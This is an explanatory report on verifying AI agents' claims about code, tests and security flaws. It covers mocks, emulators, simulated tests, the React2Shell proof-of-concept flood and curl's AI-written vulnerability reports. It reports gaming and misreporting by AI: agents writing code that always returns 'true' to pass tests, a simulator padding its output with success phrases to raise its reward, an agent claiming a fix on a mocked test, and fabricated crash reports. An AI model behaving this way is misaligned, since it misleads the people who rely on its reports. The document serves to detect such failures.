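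More than a third of the patches that removed the flaw were fragile because they blocked a route to the dangerous code but left the code in place. One of the six flaws was in Spring AI, a framework for building AI applications, which passed users' text to a component that could run it as instructions. Both models often disabled certain characters in the text before it reached that component. This stops the known attack, but an attacker might find another input that gets through. The sound repair is to use a restricted component that cannot run such instructions. A checker who only repeats the known attack would see the same result with either patch.

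The figures warrant some caution. The researchers chose complex flaws, so the results don't describe ordinary security repairs. Language models graded the patches, including ones they had written. The researchers work for 1Password, which sells security software and so benefits from attention to security risks. This was also its new research group's first project. But the company published every patch and the software it used, so outsiders can check the grading. It also acknowledges criticism that its cost limits and default settings may have limited the models' performance.

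giovannigatti (2026) got somewhat better results in a separate test of five models on 20 real flaws. The best model fixed 50% overall and 60% under the most favourable condition. The initial scores were too low because five of the security tests rejected valid fixes, and correcting those tests raised each model's score by 3 to 7 percentage points. The two studies used different flaws and grading, so they can't show how much of the gap between their results comes from the difficulty of the flaws.

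### Stronger checks, and what each one misses

The simplest improvement is a set of tests that the agent has not seen. The theatre's colleague can keep them outside the folder where the agent works, and should choose test values for which different mistakes give different answers. An order with a €20 ticket and a €10 ticket would reveal the faulty division, which an order of three tickets at the same price could not do.

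It makes sense to give the agent some example cases and keep others back, since examples helped the coding agents in *AgentSWE* up to a point. Once the agent learns why a hidden test failed, it can write code to suit that test, so the colleague needs a new one for the final check. A good hidden test checks only what was requested, but the colleague can make the mistakes that OpenAI found, such as requiring a function name that nobody asked for.

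Mutation testing shows whether the tests would catch a mistake. The checker breaks the code on purpose, runs the tests and sees whether any fail. At the theatre, the colleague could replace the price of the returned ticket with the average price in the order. If every test still passes, none of them covers the difference between the two prices, and the colleague knows which test to add. Ma and colleagues used the same idea when they emptied parts of the library.

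The result of mutation testing depends on which mistakes the checker introduces. Deleting the line that Qwen added to Django would have made the official test fail, which would have suggested that the test was good. The checker would have exposed the test's weakness only by moving the flush from one method to another. Some changes make no difference to what the program does, so a test that still passes isn't necessarily weak. Mutation testing also can't reveal a missing feature, because there is no code to change.

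Differential testing runs two versions of a program on the same inputs and compares the results. PatchDiff compared each patch with the developers' fix. A checker with a new bug doesn't have that fix, but can compare the patch with the old revision instead. The theatre's colleague could run a thousand past returns through both revisions in a test environment and list every refund that changed. Refunds for whole orders should stay the same, and refunds for single tickets should fall to the price of the ticket. This comparison would also have caught Qwen's new error in Django if the inputs had included an output object with no flush method.

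When the two versions differ, someone still has to decide which is right, as in the SWE-bench study. Comparing them also won't reveal a mistake they share, unless the checker knows what the result should have been.

Agents have so far done poorly when asked to carry out these checks themselves. In September 2026 the programmer Dan Luu described an experiment in which GPT-5.6 Sol wrote software for Zstandard, a format for compressing data. Luu varied the instructions about testing and ran each set 160 times. Agents told to use mutation testing rarely did so. Of those told to use differential testing, 135 made some attempt, but none wrote two full implementations to compare. When they wrote a piece of code twice, they tended to put the same bug in both copies.

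Agents in the experiment also often handled a stream of data in the wrong order. Their tests missed this because the sample data was the same forwards and backwards. Agents given no instructions about testing did better than average, but those given Luu's own short guide scored highest. The guide told them to use test inputs that give different results under different readings of the specification. Luu warns against drawing strong conclusions from the ranking, and the agents ignored much of the guide.

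Using the feature by hand can reveal things nobody thought to test. The tester has to use it as a real user would, which for the table library means installing it in a new project and building a page with it. Opening the agent's demonstration page would have shown a table that worked perfectly. None of the agents that worked without the tests tried their library in a browser. One considered it but decided that its existing tests "cover the logic".

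Some faults have no visible effect, and a person can try only a few cases. Someone watching Django's output would probably have accepted Qwen's patch, and nobody can type in every possible attack on Spring AI. At the theatre, the colleague can return a child's ticket and check the refund in a few minutes, but would need the comparison of past returns to cover every mix of prices and discounts.

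## Telling simulated checks from real ones

In one case that Yang and colleagues collected, a plugin for the coding agent OpenCode hung when it started. An agent rebuilt the plugin and ran a start-up test, which passed in 19 milliseconds. The agent then reported that the plugin should start without hanging. The user tried it straight away, and it still hung.

The test result was genuine, but it showed only that the plugin could start with a mock client. The test never connected the plugin to OpenCode's actual services, so it didn't show whether the plugin could start inside OpenCode, which is what the user needed to know.

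A test that uses a mock can be a real check. For example, the theatre's refund test could use a mock in place of the email service and still support a claim about the refund amount.

### Seven ways to run a check

The table lists the main ways to run a check, starting with the one in which the least is real.

| How the check runs | Example from the theatre | What it can support | What it cannot support |
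|---|---|---|---|
| A model writes the output without running anything | The agent writes that the refund test passed | Nothing about the program | Any claim that something ran or worked |
| A test uses mocks | The refund test calls a mock that accepts any amount | The website's code requests a refund of 20 | The payment company reads 20 as €20 |
| The program uses a working imitation of a service | An imitation of the payment company keeps balances and rejects refunds larger than the payment | A purchase and a refund work under the imitation's rules | The real company has the same rules |
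| Real components run in containers | The website runs with the same database software as in production | The website's database commands work on that version | The website copes with production's data, network and load |
| The program runs on staging | A colleague returns a ticket on the staging site, which uses the theatre's test account at the payment company | The refund works with staging's settings and the company's test service | Production has the same settings and data |
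| A second copy receives copied live traffic | The new version receives a copy of every customer's request | It handles the requests that customers really make, at the rate they make them | Its own payments go through, since the theatre must block them to avoid refunding customers twice |
| The program runs in production | A colleague looks up a real customer's refund | Customers got the right amount in the cases observed | Cases that haven't come up yet will work |

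The levels are ordered by how much of the system is real, not by how much a check reveals. A well-designed test with a mock reveals more about refunds than loading the staging site. Many checks mix levels. If the website and its database run in containers but the payment company is a mock, then for a claim about what customers receive, the check is only as good as a mocked test.

A simulated check can still give a sound result if the claim is narrow enough. *A Consolidated Deployment Edition of a Microservice Core-Banking Platform* (2026) compares editions of a banking platform on a single machine, using an imitation of Amazon's cloud services. The imitation reproduces the services' commands but not their delays or rate limits, and the traffic never crossed a real network. The researchers therefore present the difference between the editions as their result, and warn that the platform would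 not run at the measured speeds on Amazon's cloud.

### How often agents use mocks

Hora and Robbes (2026), in *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?*, examined more than 1.2 million commits from 2025 in 2,168 Python, JavaScript and TypeScript projects. They attributed a commit to an agent if it listed one as an author. Of the 11,035 agent commits that added or changed tests, 3,934 (36%) added mocks, compared with 26% of the other commits that added or changed tests.

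To detect mocks, the researchers searched the names in the test code for words such as "mock", "stub", "fake", "dummy" and "spy". They counted a commit if a matching name appeared in the lines it added but not in the lines it deleted. They inspected 100 of the counted commits, and 94 contained mocks. That inspection doesn't measure how many mocks with other names the search missed.

The gap was smaller when Hora and Robbes compared agents with other contributors to the same projects. In 179 projects with at least 50 agent commits, the median shares were 36% for agents and 28% for everyone else, a difference they class as small. In 282 projects with 10 to 49 agent commits, the shares were 27% and 24%, which they class as a negligible difference.

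These figures are not evidence that the agents' mocks were wrong. The researchers counted whether a commit added a mock, not whether the mock behaved like the real component or whether the test could have used the real one. A mock is sensible when a test would otherwise charge a real credit card. The method also counts a commit with one mock the same as a commit with fifty, and an agent that writes more new tests per commit will tend to add more mocks. Still, mocks are common enough in agents' tests that a checker should look for them before accepting a passing result.

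### What a fixed answer leaves out

A mock's usual weakness is that it covers only what its author expected. *MockMaster* (Asif, Puerto and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a program that rents out beach equipment. The program gets a forecast from a weather service and refuses the rental if there is a storm warning or dangerous wind. Just before it completes the booking, a safety check stops the program if the forecast contains anything other than sun or clouds.

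A developer who writes the mock by hand will probably include a sunny day and a stormy one, and the program will handle both. But a distant storm can produce high surf on a calm, sunny day. That forecast passes the first set of conditions and then trips the safety check, so the program crashes. The fault could go unnoticed for a long time in production because such weather is rare.

MockMaster reads a service's specification, the published description of its commands and answers, and uses a language model to suggest varied values for each part of an answer. It combines those values and runs the same test repeatedly with different answers, including errors and timeouts. On ten benchmark services, this exposed more distinct failures than tests with developers' own mocks or live services. For one service, the number rose from 7 to 22. Generating the mocks cost less than $0.20 per service on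 average.

Varied answers make a mocked test more demanding, but they come from the specification, not the service. *MIRAGE* (2026) makes the same point about other specification-based tools, which match a service's interface but not its behaviour. A generated mock would still miss the theatre's confusion of euros and cents if the payment company's specification describes the refund amount only as a whole number.

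### Imitations of cloud services

An emulator is a more complete stand-in than a mock. It runs as a separate program, keeps the data the software stores, and uses it to answer later requests. A developer can usually switch between the emulator and the real service by changing one address in the settings.

In *Fidelity of Cloud Emulators*, Mazhar, Alam and colleagues measured how closely two widely used emulators match the real services. Azurite is Microsoft's emulator for its own Azure storage services, and LocalStack is another company's emulator for Amazon's cloud, AWS. The researchers sent the same requests to each emulator and the real service, then compared the answers, error messages and stored data. They found differences in 94 of the 255 operations they tested, or 37%.

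Some of these differences let faulty code pass. Azurite accepted an upload with a malformed URL and reported success, while Azure rejected the same request. Others made correct code fail, as when LocalStack rejected a valid request because it misapplied Amazon's region rules. A failure on an emulator therefore does not by itself show that an agent's report is false.

An operation counted toward the 37% after a single mismatch, even one in an error message that most programs ignore, so the figure is not the chance that a test on an emulator will mislead. The researchers also ran the tests of ten open-source projects both ways. In five projects, some tests gave different results, and in one of these, Durabletask, 78% did. None of the comparisons covered speed or recovery from faults, which local emulators don't try to reproduce.

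Developers use emulators partly to avoid the cost of cloud services, but a single check on the real service can cost little. Mazhar and colleagues ran all 189 cloud tests of a project called Orleans 500 times on real Azure services for $74.50, or about 15 cents per run. A team that runs its tests hundreds of times a week may want an emulator for everyday work, but it could still afford one run on the real service before accepting an agent's claim.

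### What simulation does better than a real run

Real services are poorly suited to some tests. StrongDM's AI team was building software that manages people's permissions across several connected services, and its agents wrote all the code without human review. In *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*, McCarthy (2026), the company's technology chief, explains that ordinary tests were not enough because agents found shortcuts, such as code that always returns "true". The team wrote scenarios describing what a user would do from start to finish, and often kept them outside the code. It ran them against working imitations of Okta (a login service), Jira, Slack, Google Docs, Google Drive and Google Sheets.

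StrongDM's *Digital Twin Universe* explains why the team uses imitations of services. The team can run thousands of scenarios an hour without reaching the services' usage limits, paying for each request or triggering their abuse defences. It can also replay a scenario under the same conditions and try failures that would be dangerous or impossible on a live service. For example, a faulty program that removed every employee's access could lock a whole company out of its real Okta account, but it would do no harm in an imitation.

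Repeatability matters most for programs that run on several machines at once, since a fault may appear only when messages arrive in an unusual order. Deterministic simulation testing addresses this problem. Brooker and Desai's *Systems Correctness Practices at AWS* describes how developers run the whole system inside a simulator that controls every source of randomness, including timing and message order. Developers can then make a machine fail at a chosen moment or have the simulator try many different orders.

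A simulated test can run the real program. According to TigerBeetle's *Protocol-Aware Deterministic Simulation Testing* (2026), the simulator for the company's database runs the actual database code and replaces only physical parts such as the network and storage. TigerBeetle's *Deterministic Simulation Testing* adds that a seed (the run's starting number) and a commit identifier are enough to replay any failure exactly. One minute in the simulator covers what would take days of testing in real time. This kind of record is ideal for independent reproduction because a checker can use the two values to repeat the run without relying on the agent's description.

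Simulated failures are useful because programs often handle errors badly. Brooker and Desai cite a 2014 study in which 92% of catastrophic failures in the distributed systems examined began with a minor error that the software mishandled. *Closing the verification loop*, by Keles, Menon and colleagues, describes such a fault in Helix, a data-streaming system that agents built at the monitoring company Datadog. Helix discarded data from memory before it had finished saving it to disk. When the simulator made the disk fail at that moment, Helix never retried the save, and the data was lost. Each simulated run took about five seconds, but a tester on staging could have waited months for a disk to fail at that moment.

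### A blind spot in a good simulator

Real code in a simulator still receives artificial input. TigerBeetle's *Fuzzer Blind Spots (Meet Jepsen!)* (2025) describes a bug that the company's own tests missed for this reason. TigerBeetle had hired Kyle Kingsbury to test its database with Jepsen, his testing software. Kingsbury created a money transfer and later searched for transfers matching both a certain account and a certain label. The search should have found the transfer but returned nothing.

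Four of TigerBeetle's automated testing programs ran searches, and two of them, including the simulator, combined conditions in the way needed to trigger the bug. Both prepared their searches in advance and created each transfer to match exactly one of them. This made the results easy to check, since counting the matches was enough, but it also meant that matching transfers were always next to each other in the database's indexes. The faulty code ran only when a search had to skip entries that didn't match, which never happened in these tests.

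The developers rewrote the test to create random transfers, run random searches and compare every result with a detailed model of the database. The new test easily found the bug, which the old one could have run for years without finding. A large number of simulated runs is therefore weak evidence unless the inputs vary enough to exercise the claimed behaviour.

### Comparing an imitation with the real thing

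An imitation deserves trust to the extent that somebody has recently sent the same requests to it and the real service and received the same answers. StrongDM says it built its imitations from the services' documentation and from unusual behaviour it had observed, then compared them with the live services until it stopped finding differences.

The company doesn't say how many differences it found, how many requests it compared or how often it repeats the comparison. Willison (2026) saw a demonstration in October 2025 and confirms in *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software* that the imitations existed and that simulated users were working through scenarios on them. He adds that agents wrote the imitations from public documentation, and that the team aimed for full compatibility with the services' most popular client libraries, the ready-made code other programs use to connect to them.

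Compatibility with a client library is a useful but limited target, because a library may accept any correctly formatted answer, even one the real service would not have given. Documentation has gaps too. Mazhar and colleagues found that the specification for one Azure service gave the allowed values for only 63 of 107 parameters, and that none of the specifications described how the operations behave.

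Amazon has an easier task because it owns both the service and its imitation. *High Fidelity Models for Large Scale Stateful Services (Operational Systems)* (Jaber, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes models of Amazon's storage service S3 that the company checks continuously as its developers change the service. Brooker and Desai describe another Amazon tool that compares the logs of running systems with a formal model of how they should behave. An outside team can't see changes to a service before they happen, so its imitation may be wrong from the day the provider releases an update.

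The theatre could run a nightly job that sends the same 20 requests to its imitation and to the payment company's test service, then lists any answers that differ. One request should be a refund whose amount the job reads back afterwards, since both services might reply "accepted" but credit different sums. If the company starts rejecting refunds on orders older than 90 days, the job will detect the change only if one of the 20 requests is for a refund on an order that old. Where the theatre already knows of a difference, it can run the affected tests on the real service and the rest on the imitation, as Mazhar and colleagues suggest.

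### Datadog's comparison on copied traffic

Keles and colleagues also describe a replacement for Redis, an in-memory database that many companies use to speed up their websites. A single agent, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.5, produced a working version within a few hours. It compiled and passed its tests, but many details were wrong. For example, some error messages looked reasonable but differed from those of Redis.

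The engineers added checks one layer at a time. They compared each answer with that of a very simple reference program, simulated faults, and ran Redis's official tests for the commands the replacement supported. They then set up a second group of servers running the replacement alongside a group running Redis 8.4, and gave both the same workload, drawn from one of Datadog's internal caching systems.

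The replacement responded about as quickly as Redis but used eight times as much memory, partly because the agent had tuned it for a demanding speed test, so it reserved a large block of memory at startup. The agent suggested three changes that cut memory use by 87%, which would bring it to roughly the level of Redis. The earlier checks had looked for wrong answers, and a program can answer every request correctly while using far too much memory.

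This is Datadog's own account, and the company sells the kind of monitoring that the article recommends. The comparison took place in a staging environment, and the article doesn't give its duration or traffic volume. The published results cover speed and memory, not whether the two groups of servers returned the same answers. The measurements came from Datadog's monitoring system, but the agent read them and judged that the replacement worked. The results support the claim that the replacement could handle this caching system's workload on staging, but not that it could replace Redis for another company, whose programs may use commands that this workload never uses.

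### When a model predicts the output

In some research systems, a language model replaces the computer that would run the code. The agent in *SWE-World* (2026) can read and edit real files, but when it tries to run the program, a model predicts the output. When the agent submits its work, another model acts as a "virtual test runner" and writes the test results. This lets researchers train agents without running containers. But an agent in such a system could report that all tests had passed and show detailed results for tests that were never run.

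*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) shows how these predictions can become biased towards success. The Qwen team trained a model to predict what a terminal, website, phone or other environment would return after each action. Part of the training used reinforcement learning, with a second language model scoring the predictions. The simulator learned to add phrases such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated" to its predictions, which raised its scores without making the predictions more accurate.

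The team used three remedies, which it describes as effective. It based a tenth of the reward on programs that marked predictions simply right or wrong. It had the judge compare predictable content with the real output word for word, so that self-praise there earned nothing. It also showed the judge only the predicted output, not the simulator's reasoning. The problem shows that a simulator will drift away from the real system if its training rewards outputs that merely look right, but because it arose during training, it doesn't show that the finished simulator gives false assurances.

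*From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026) describes a simulator that is instructed not to help the agent and to reproduce the errors that the real environment would produce. It also has to consult records of real sessions before it answers. That should make its predictions more realistic, but a predicted test result is not evidence that the agent's code works, because the code hasn't run.

### Questions that expose a simulated check

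Agents rarely say in their work reports that a check was simulated, so the checker has to find out what the check replaced. The theatre's colleague can search the test files for Hora and Robbes's search terms, such as "mock", "stub" and "fake". The colleague can also read the settings, where an address such as "localhost" means that the program was connecting to something on the same machine and not to the payment company. An agent may also have altered the application itself to make a test possible, and comparing it with the released code would reveal this. A very short running time can be another clue, because nineteen milliseconds leaves little time for a plugin to wait for real services.

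The colleague should then find out who wrote the replacement. If the same agent wrote both the refund code and the replacement, both may contain the same mistake about euros and cents. The payment company's test service is a better choice, since its builders know which unit the real service uses. If the theatre or another company wrote the replacement, the colleague should ask when someone last compared it with the real service, and on which requests.

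The colleague can also ask what the check would have shown if the real part had failed, and can often find out by making it fail. They cut the test machine's connection to the payment company and run the refund test again. If the test still passes, it never depended on the company's answer and can't support a claim about the money a customer receives. If it fails with a connection error, it at least tries to contact the company. The colleague then restores the connection, repeats the refund and reads the amount in the theatre's test account.

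## Testing security claims against unmodified software

A security claim is a claim that an attacker can make a program do something it should never do, such as hand over other people's data. The usual evidence is a proof of concept, a small program or set of steps meant to show that the flaw is real. Repeating it isn't enough to check the claim, because whoever wrote the proof of concept also chose the system it runs on.

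Suppose an agent reports that the framework behind a theatre's website lets any stranger run commands on the server. As proof, it uses the framework to build a demonstration site with a page that runs whatever a visitor types as a command. A colleague opens the page, types a command and sees it run. The result is repeatable, but the vulnerability is in the page the agent wrote. That page would be unsafe on any framework, and the theatre's site doesn't have one like it.

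To test the framework itself, the colleague needs to run the released software with its real dependencies and ordinary configuration, changing nothing to make the test work.

### Six conditions for the test

| Condition | Mistake it prevents |
|---|---|
| The software is an official release, downloaded from its maker | The reporter's copy contains an extra fault or lacks a defence |
| The version is one that the claim covers | The colleague tests a version without the flaw and rejects a true report |
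| The configuration is the default or one that the documentation describes | The reporter switched off a protection or ignored a written warning |
| The tester starts with only the access a real attacker would have | The steps need an administrator's password, and an administrator could do the same harm without the flaw |
| The same steps fail on the patched version | Something other than the flaw causes the effect |
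| Harmless input does not produce the effect | The server crashes or stalls whatever anyone sends it |

If the attack succeeds on both the affected and the patched version, either the patch doesn't work or the demonstration never depended on the flaw. If the maker has not released a patch yet, the colleague can apply one that came with the report. But AI-written security patches often leave the flaw in place, so a second success would be only weak evidence that the demonstration didn't depend on the flaw.

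The comparison with harmless input is easy to forget. If a proof of concept makes the site hang for ten seconds, the colleague should also send an ordinary request of the same size. If that request also takes ten seconds, the site is just slow.

This testing belongs on an isolated machine with no real passwords, because a proof of concept is often code written by a stranger. Running it against someone else's live site without permission would be an attack.

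### React2Shell: demonstrations of the wrong flaw

Next.js is a framework built on React, and both can run part of a website's code on the server. On 3 December 2025 their developers disclosed and patched a flaw, soon nicknamed React2Shell, that let a stranger run commands on the server without logging in. It received the maximum severity score of 10.0. Lachlan Davidson had found the flaw and reported it privately to Meta on 29 November. He held back the details to give people time to update.

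Others tried to work out the flaw from the published patch. According to the security company Miggo, the patch ran to about 700 lines and mixed the fix with many unrelated changes, so researchers looked for the flaw in the wrong parts of it. Supposed proofs of concept began to spread within hours.

Early on 4 December, Davidson (2025), in *React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182)*, gave a rule for rejecting many of the proofs of concept. A proof of concept is invalid if it works only when the site's developer has deliberately let visitors call dangerous functions, such as those that run commands or write files. Next.js manages the list of functions visitors can call, and the dangerous ones are not on it. A site that did expose them would be unsafe with or without React2Shell. Such a proof of concept would probably still work after the update, so running it on the patched version could have shown that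 it was invalid.

Davidson worried most about false negatives, tests that report no problem where there is one. If a company ran one of these programs against its own site and the site had never exposed the functions, nothing would happen. The company might then conclude that it was safe and delay the update, leaving the real flaw in place. Publications and some vulnerability databases had already cited the invalid programs, so even a careful company could have found them through sources it trusted. Davidson also feared that people would be unprepared when a genuine proof of concept appeared. He presented these as risks and did not identify a company that had been misled.

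There was little time to correct such a mistake, because a working proof of concept began circulating about 30 hours after the disclosure. The security company Rapid7 had validated it by the afternoon of 4 December, US Eastern time, according to its report *React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182)* (2025). The next morning, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added React2Shell to its list of flaws that attackers are known to exploit.

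False programs continued to appear after that. *React2Shell Exploits on GitHub* (Baines, 2025) reports that the security company VulnCheck reviewed them by hand, and by noon on 10 December had approved 128 programs and blocked 127. Baines writes that the first wave was almost entirely useless AI-generated code, and that genuine development took off only after the working example appeared. Popularity did little to distinguish approved programs from blocked ones, since 72 of the approved programs had no GitHub stars, which users give to mark interest, and another 21 had one.

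The 128 programs VulnCheck approved include scanners, which look for the flaw without exploiting it. Trend Micro's *CVE-2025-55182* reports a worse result, with most of about 145 proofs of concept failing to trigger the flaw. The companies may have collected different programs or judged them differently. Both sell security products, but in both counts about half or fewer of the programs labelled as React2Shell exploits were usable.

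Trend Micro warns that fake scanners can report a vulnerable system as "not vulnerable", steal passwords or install malware. One table in its article lists React 19.0.0 as fixed, but another part lists version 19.0.0 of the affected React server packages as vulnerable. Someone who tested 19.0.0 as the patched version could see the attack succeed and wrongly conclude that the patch had failed. The software makers' advisories are a safer source for affected and fixed versions.

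Even the right version number can be hard to find on a given system. Next.js includes its own copy of React instead of listing it as an ordinary dependency. Davidson notes that many tools that scan a project's dependencies miss this copy, so Next.js received a separate public identifier for the flaw.

An invalid proof of concept can still do harm. The security company Cyble observed attackers running flawed ones against large parts of the internet, and says the attackers still found a few unusual configurations that were vulnerable. A company that finds such a configuration on its own site should fix it, but the result doesn't show whether the site is also vulnerable to React2Shell.

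### Scanner hits on protected systems

By the evening of 4 December, good scanners could reliably detect unpatched Next.js sites. People ran them across the internet and sent the results to companies' bug bounty programmes, which pay for reports of security flaws. Davidson warned that many of these reports might be false positives.

The scanners were right about the software. But some hosting providers had worked with the React and Next.js teams before the disclosure and added protections, both in a filter in front of the running system and inside the system itself. To Davidson's knowledge, many customers with affected versions were protected anyway.

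A scanner hit supports the claim that the theatre's site runs an affected version, but it doesn't establish that a stranger can run commands on the site. That depends on the theatre's own configuration, including anything its hosting provider has added, so a test on a fresh copy of Next.js can't establish it either.

Davidson said he could not share any method that would identify a vulnerable site with certainty, and advised anyone in doubt to update. This advice was sensible because patching a site would usually take less work than proving it didn't need the patch. Trend Micro had also seen many ways around the filters that companies were relying on.

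### curl: from invented crashes to real bugs

curl is a free program and library for transferring data over the internet. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, estimates in *The pressure* that it has perhaps 30 billion installations. Over the years he has published how many security reports the project receives and how many its security team confirms:

| Period | Reports | Confirmed as vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
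| Two years to spring 2022 | 129 | 13% |
| 2019 to about the start of 2024 | 415 | 15% |
| January to early July 2025 | About two a week | About 5% |
| By April 2026 | About double the 2025 rate | 15–16% |

Stenberg (2025), in *Death by a thousand slops*, describes about a fifth of the security reports submitted to curl in the first half of 2025 as AI slop, and he suspected AI in others. Three or four of the security team's seven members each spent between half an hour and three hours on every report, so a single false one could take up to 12 hours of work. Some members had only about three hours a week for curl.

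*Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026) recounts Stenberg's description of a May 2025 report that claimed an attack on curl's code for HTTP/3, a recent version of the web's transfer protocol. The report included a proof of concept, set-up instructions and output from a debugger, a tool that shows what a program is doing when it fails. But the function named as the cause did not exist in curl, and the debugger session was fake. Stenberg said he had wasted far too much time on the report. In his October 2026 slides, *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, he debunks a similar report in which the crash never happens either. A person who had built curl and run the steps before sending such a report would have seen that it did not crash.

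AI was already producing good reports too. In the 13 December 2025 issue of his email newsletter, *Daniel's week*, Stenberg wrote that AI tools had found all three vulnerabilities then awaiting publication. In the following week's issue, he counted 12 submissions through HackerOne, the platform curl used for reports, none of them confirmed.

curl ended its bug bounty on 31 January 2026. It had paid more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities since 2019, but Stenberg said that fewer than one in 20 reports had been real since the start of 2025. He hoped that ending the payments would remove the incentive to submit made-up reports. The project also moved its security reports to GitHub, found the system unsuitable, and returned to HackerOne on 1 March.

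In *High-Quality Chaos*, Stenberg (2026) reported that by late April slop was no longer a problem and the share of confirmed reports was back at 15–16%. Almost every report now involved AI. Many of the unconfirmed reports described real bugs that were not vulnerabilities, so false reports had fallen by more than the confirmation rate suggests.

It's hard to say how much of this came from ending the bounty. Reward-seekers may have left, but AI tools were also improving, and curl changed platforms twice in the same period. Report volume soon exceeded its 2025 level even though curl no longer paid for reports, so money was not the only motive for submitting them.

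The problem since then has been the number of reports. curl stopped accepting them for all of July. In October it received about ten a day for a stretch, according to *Daniel's week* of 24 October 2026. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, announced that from 26 October researchers should submit flaws of low or medium severity publicly on GitHub, where more people could help assess them. Reports of severe flaws stay private because public reporting gives attackers slightly more time to use a flaw before users receive the fix. Two days after that announcement, Stenberg (2026), in *ignore the slop*, rejected suggestions that curl should ignore AI-generated reports, since they were now "typically accurate and correct, even if much too wordy".

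### What comes with a report now

A reproducer is a script or program that triggers the reported fault. Writing one used to be a difficult part of a researcher's work, but Stenberg says AI tools now often produce good ones after "a prompt or two". In his guide *Do excellent vulnerability reports*, he asks for a self-contained reproducer, the version it ran on and, if possible, the earliest version with the fault. If a report has no reproducer, the maintainers have to write one themselves, because they need it to understand the fault and test the fix.

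A working reproduction can help maintainers confirm a security claim quickly. In September 2026, Luna Tong at Anthropic reported a flaw in curl that could, in rare conditions, let a malicious server run code on a computer that was uploading a file to it. Tong had found the flaw with Anthropic's OSS Scanner, which searches open-source projects for security flaws, and gave the curl team a complete container image in which to reproduce it. The team confirmed the flaw within hours and brought its next release forward by two weeks. It rated the severity as high, curl's first such rating since 2023, but not critical, because an attack would depend on many details of the victim's system and would most likely just crash the program.

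A container saves the checker from building the environment, but the reporter set up that environment. To meet the first condition, the checker should confirm that the copy of curl inside is the official release, or rebuild the container with a fresh download.

curl is written in the language C, in which a faulty program can read or write memory that it has already released. This may have no visible effect, or may cause a crash much later in an unrelated place. The curl project therefore uses memory-error detectors, which report the bad access when it happens. One of them, Valgrind, can run a released program as it is. Others, known as sanitizers, need a special build of the program. An error report from a sanitizer is strong evidence that the code is wrong, but the checker still has to run the ordinary release to see what an attacker could do with the error.

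Some reports also include a patch. Stenberg finds even incomplete patches useful because they help the team understand the fault. The checker can also test the patch by running the reproducer with and without it, as with any other fix.

The curl project joined the OSS Scanner programme in the autumn. On 5 November it received an automated email reporting 45 vulnerabilities. According to *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026), the findings came in one large archive, with a report and reproducer for each and a patch for many. Anthropic's analysis rated one vulnerability as medium severity and the other 44 as low, and also listed 23 ordinary bugs. In *Daniel's week* of 14 November 2026, Stenberg wrote that the team considered five of the 45 confirmed vulnerabilities and almost all of the rest "just bugs".

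### A real bug that is not a vulnerability

A vulnerability is a bug that an attacker can use to harm someone. A reproducer shows that the program misbehaves under certain conditions, but not whether an attacker could create those conditions or would gain anything by doing so.

*Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Stenberg, 2026) describes a report that curl received in May 2026. Someone had produced the report with Mythos, an Anthropic model known for finding security flaws, and it listed five "Confirmed security vulnerabilities". After several hours of work, the curl team agreed that one was a vulnerability and rated it low severity. Of the other four, three were limitations that curl's documentation already described, and one was an ordinary bug.

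According to the report, the model had rechecked every finding by reading the source code. Running the code might not have helped with the three documented limitations, because curl would have behaved just as the report described, but reading curl's documentation would have helped. The report also described about 20 ordinary bugs with hardly any false positives, so the model was much better at finding faults than at judging whether they endangered anyone. A review by the security company Trail of Bits, in cooperation with OpenAI, had a similar outcome. It listed 22 issues of varying severity, and as of 12 June 2026 curl was treating one as a confirmed vulnerability, according to that date's *Daniel's week*.

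In another case, a researcher found that curl could accept the wrong security certificate for a web address that began with a dot. The curl team fixed the bug on 8 December 2025 but decided that an attack was too unlikely for the bug to count as a vulnerability. The internet's address system does not allow such names, so an attacker would generally need access to the victim's own computer or network to make one work.

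The researcher appealed to MITRE, which handles disputes over CVEs, the public identifiers for security flaws. MITRE asked curl for its reasons three times between February and June 2026, then agreed with the project. Applying the condition about an attacker's real starting access would have led to the same result.

It is sometimes harder to decide whether a bug is a vulnerability. In 2022 a researcher showed that a malicious server could send curl into an endless loop by closing a connection at the wrong moment. Stenberg replied that a server could already keep a transfer open forever by sending nothing, and that the bug seriously affected only applications that allowed endless transfers. But curl sets no time limit by default, so the attack worked in the default configuration. Stenberg called it a terribly annoying bug and not a vulnerability, and the researcher disagreed. Reproducing the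 loop would confirm that the bug exists but not settle whether it is a vulnerability.

AI tools have made such decisions more frequent. Stenberg describes reports that rely on sequences of curl's options that no real application is likely to use, or that would fail so obviously that any developer would notice. Each published CVE prompts security teams around the world to assess and install an update, so he wants to reject more reports of flaws that pose no danger to existing users.

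The curl team has an interest in the outcome because every confirmed vulnerability means more work for it. A stricter standard would lower the share of confirmed reports even if their quality stayed the same, so the recent figures may not be fully comparable with the older ones. The public process offers some protection against this. Stenberg explains in *Scrutinize our assessments* that the team labels each public report as awaiting assessment, no vulnerability, low or medium, and that anyone can argue for a different label.

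### When agents reproduce the reports

A project that receives ten reports a day would benefit from having an agent run the reproducers. Sfaxi and Guillaume (2026), in *Automatically Reproducing Bug Bounty Reports with AI Agents*, describe a system that does this at Konvu, a security company. They found that setting up the software was often the hardest part, because a report usually explains the attack but not how to build a system on which it could work.

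The system divides the job among several agents. One reads the report and the source code and writes a plan specifying the version, features and user accounts needed. Another installs the software and corrects the plan when something fails. The system then runs a short test with harmless requests to check that an attacker's machine can reach the relevant part of the program. If it can't, the system stops. Otherwise, another agent carries out the attack and collects the evidence.

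Sfaxi and Guillaume give one example in detail, a flaw in a plugin for Mattermost, a workplace chat program. Any logged-in user could exploit the flaw to read private files on the server. The agent had to install Mattermost 9.11.7 with a database, the plugin and an ordinary user account for the attacker. It ran into six problems:

- Mattermost crashed at startup because it lacked permission to read its own settings.
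- A tool altered the special character in the users' passwords, so nobody could log in.
- The plan assumed that the plugin was on by default, but Mattermost had not installed it.
- The plugin refused every request that lacked an extra piece of information, which the main program did not require.
- The report gave the wrong address for one of the steps.
- The attack in the report crashed the server's code before it could read a file.

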